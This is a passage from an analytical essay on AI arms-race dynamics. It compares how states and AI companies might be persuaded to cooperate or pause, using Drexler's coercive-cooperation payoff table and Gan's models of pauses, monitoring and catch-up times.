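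AI might also eventually help enforce promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries building the terms of a treaty into their automated armies, so that neither army could break it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could commit itself without a treaty, for instance by writing principles about sovereignty into the specifications that its AI models are meant to follow. But training doesn't always produce the intended behavior, and researchers can't yet prove to another country how a model will behave.

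Changes of leadership make long-term agreements harder to keep. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. At least two American presidents would have to honor the agreement. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after his predecessor agreed to it.

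Company founders often stay in charge longer. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since he started it in 2004. A leader who expects to still be in charge in ten years has more reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises. But that leader can also expect to enjoy the power that comes with winning, which some founders may value more than money.

### Drexler's case for states

Drexler developed his argument about states in two essays in May 2025. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) describes two great powers that each choose between cooperating on defense and trying to dominate the other. Its numbers are only illustrative.

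| | B cooperates | B seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 95, B gets 95 | A gets −100, B gets 100 |
| **A seeks dominance** | A gets 100, B gets −100 | Each gets either 100 or −100, and neither knows which |

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because, in a world of abundance, controlling everything adds little to what a fair share can buy. A state guaranteed 95 should gamble on dominance only if its chance of winning is above 97.5 percent. The risk-neutral company in the pool of 1,000 would gamble at 56 percent. The state needs much better odds because it could lose far more than it could gain.

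*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) argues that no state can count on winning such a race. Experts disagree about what the next AI systems will be able to do, and governments don't know what their rivals know. Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before the operation, Volt Typhoon, came to light in 2023. New weapons also tend to perform unexpectedly when armies first use them.

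A state's confidence in victory could itself be dangerous, because its rival might strike before it was too late. Drexler mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centers hundreds of kilometers away without directly harming anyone. A government might launch such an attack, gambling that its enemy would respond in kind rather than attack its cities.

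Drexler thinks states still race mainly because they don't believe that defense can give them lasting security. Military institutions also plan for winning and losing, and each side fears that the other would exploit any move towards cooperation. He proposes "coercive cooperation", in which a state pressures its rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe, while a warning describes what would happen anyway, such as the growing danger to both countries if the arms race continues.

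Drexler's table doesn't quite support his claim that confident, well-informed states would choose to cooperate. A state that is certain its rival will cooperate can still get 100 instead of 95 by seeking dominance. If an arms race is worth zero on average, seeking dominance is also better than cooperating when the rival seeks dominance. So the states need some way to detect cheating, though a fairly weak one would do. If getting caught leads to an arms race, a 5 percent chance of detection is enough to cancel the extra 5 points.

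In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) doesn't expect governments to change course now. In his scenario, they continue to compete for now but prepare detailed plans for a "pivot" to defense for when the dangers become obvious. Arms manufacturers would still have plenty of work, since they would build the defensive systems.

### When wealth buys weapons

The most serious objection to this case is that states can turn wealth into military power. In Drexler's pool of 1,000, an actor whose rival takes 90 percent still has two hundred times what it started with. But if each spends a tenth of its resources on weapons, the rival spends 90 and the actor spends 10. The actor is much richer than before but much less safe. Military strength is largely relative, so it behaves like a fixed pool however fast the economy grows.

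Fast growth can also widen the gap between two countries. If one country's economy is always a year behind the other's and both grow by 10 percent a year, the leader's economy is 1.1 times as large as the follower's. If both double every year, the leader's is twice as large. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have considered uneven growth a cause of war. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) argues that AI is already changing what determines military power, and that much now depends on whether the United States and Europe can rebuild their defense and other industries.

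Even perfectly equal growth would carry a risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that states with much larger industrial bases could build much larger nuclear arsenals, and a war fought with these would be far more destructive.

Drexler replies in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that one actor's resources "need not threaten the security of another", even if they are much greater than the other's. He expects advanced AI to let countries build defensive systems on an enormous scale and check that their rivals' systems are only defensive. This could work even if defense costs more than attack. If it takes ten interceptors to stop one missile, a country can protect itself by building ten interceptors for each of its rival's missiles, as long as inspectors verify that the rival isn't building more missiles.

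He bases this on work by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states find it easiest to live together when defense has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can then make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe.

Missile defenses can also help an attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a country with excellent defenses could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation. Its rival might therefore feel pressure to strike before the defenses were ready. Drexler's plan would probably need both countries to build their defenses at a similar pace, with each able to monitor the other.

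The order in which he expects new capabilities to arrive is also a problem for his argument. He expects secure software first, then better verification, then enormous manufacturing capacity, and only then the mass deployment of defenses. Factories able to mass-produce weapons would therefore exist before the defenses meant to make those weapons useless. The essays also don't include a defensive design detailed enough to test. If defense works as he hopes, abundance should ease competition between states more than between companies. Until those defenses are in place, each country has good reason to worry about how its rival will spend its new wealth.

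### How long a pause could last

Gan models a pause between two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

In the model, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research, but after that the leader loses its lead. If both countries pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI can end the danger from the other's. Without that assumption, the probability of catastrophe with the 24-month pause is 79 percent.

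An agreement to pause gets harder to keep over time. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can move faster than it could have earlier. The time the trailing country needs to catch up drops from 12 months at the beginning to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The countries have to monitor each other more closely to catch cheating in time.

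Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for full strategic control, which the two would split equally in a race. After allowing for the risk of catastrophe and other costs, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while its rival gets 0.6. Deterring cheating requires at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, compared with 5 percent for Drexler's numbers, because Gan's countries value control more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. With Gan's assumed monitoring costs, enough monitoring stays within that limit only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which holds until about month 19.

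How abundance changes these results depends on what it makes more valuable. The next table applies Gan's formulas to other values, with monitoring costs unchanged. Gan reports only the first row.

| | Value of surviving | Value of full control | Shortest catch-up time at which a pause can hold | Pause can hold until about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 1 | 4 | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
| Survival is worth twice as much | 2 | 4 | 4.3 months | Month 31 |
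| Control is worth twice as much | 1 | 8 | 8.9 months | Month 11 |
| Both are worth twice as much | 2 | 8 | 6.8 months | Month 19 |

A richer future eases competition between states if it makes life better for every country that survives, but intensifies it if it mainly makes control more valuable. This matches the result for companies in Gan's other model, where the speed of a race depends on the ratio of the prize to what each company keeps whether or not it wins.

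The benefit doesn't grow steadily, though. If surviving is worth 5 and control is still worth 4, a country that catches its rival cheating gets 3.8 by staying paused and 3.4 by joining a dangerous race, so it would stay paused. The rival knows this and has no reason to fear being caught. Monitoring therefore can't deter it from cheating, which yields 6.4 compared with 6.1 for keeping the agreement. The problem disappears only when surviving is worth more than 8, because cheating then yields less than the pause even if nobody responds. Moderate abundance could therefore undermine a pause, even though much greater abundance would make it secure.

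Countries that are more evenly matched have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the pause could never begin with Gan's original values and costs, but it could if monitoring cost half as much. Gan chose these values to illustrate the model, and nobody knows what governments would give up for control.

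### How each race drives the other

Companies often cite China when they argue against slowing down. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation, though some who tell this story probably believe it. China's public behavior can't rule out a secret program, but it is weak evidence that an American company would give China control of the future by slowing down.

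Rendall and colleagues think China might feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. American politicians already treat leading developers as national assets. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended that the government create a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But US policy hasn't been consistent, since his administration also allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

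If a government thinks its security depends on a company, it may protect that company from regulation and bankruptcy. In principle, that protection makes losing less frightening. But owners who expect a rescue can also take larger risks at the taxpayer's expense.

Competition between American companies may be speeding up the foreign rival they warn about. In Gan's model, the follower learns most of what it knows from the leader, so discoveries made in the leader's domestic race soon help the follower too. If knowledge leaked abroad at half the rate, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader used the extra time to pause for longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. Better security at American developers would therefore make it safer for the American government to slow them down.

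A government can impose a pace on all its companies that none would choose alone, but a foreign competitor limits how slow that pace can be. In Gan's domestic model, the common rule that is best for the three companies would slow them so much that another country, if it kept racing, would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until they finish, they would have to use at least 0.85 percent of their computing power for capability research. The safest constant level for that share is 2.5 percent, at which the probability of catastrophe is 57 percent and more than half of the danger comes from the other country. A government could reduce the probability to 41 percent by requiring companies to use 5 percent of their computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety.

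Some domestic rules could backfire. One rule Gan tests slows companies whenever the monthly danger reaches a ceiling. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no foreign competitor, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent when there is one. This is because the leader slows down late in development, when its own AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. A government that wants to slow its companies safely therefore has to consider the timing of a delay as well as its length.

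### Whether companies are easier to calm

A company has less to fear from a rival's success than a state does. A rival company can spend its profits on chips and researchers to pull further ahead, as a rich state can buy weapons, but it can't invade. Companies therefore don't need verified defenses before they can safely trust each other. Money can also settle more of their disputes, because investors will usually give up for a good price, whereas few countries would sell their independence.

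Companies also answer to a government that can impose the same limit on every developer in its country and punish any that break it, so none has to rely on its rivals' goodwill. No government has that authority over both the United States and China.

But without such a law, the promise of abundance probably eases competition between companies less than competition between states. In the example of the $1,000 billion gain, the losing country still receives $450 billion, while the losing developer receives nothing and may have computing contracts to pay for. States can also bargain over more things. The United States could offer China lower tariffs in return for inspections of Chinese data centers. Anthropic has little to offer OpenAI except money, technology or shares, and competition law makes some of the most useful deals risky.

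The number of rivals also matters. Gan cites research showing that cooperation is easier among a few players with a large shared stake. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and no third country is likely to catch up quickly. Among companies, however, newcomers such as xAI have caught up fast, so developers that agreed to slow down would have to worry about newcomers as well as each other.

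On balance, a state that feels secure should be easier than a company to persuade with a promise of abundance, while companies should be easier than states to restrain by law. Both approaches depend on governments feeling secure. A government that expects its rival to use AI against it will put little value on a share of future wealth and will be reluctant to slow down the companies it relies on for protection.
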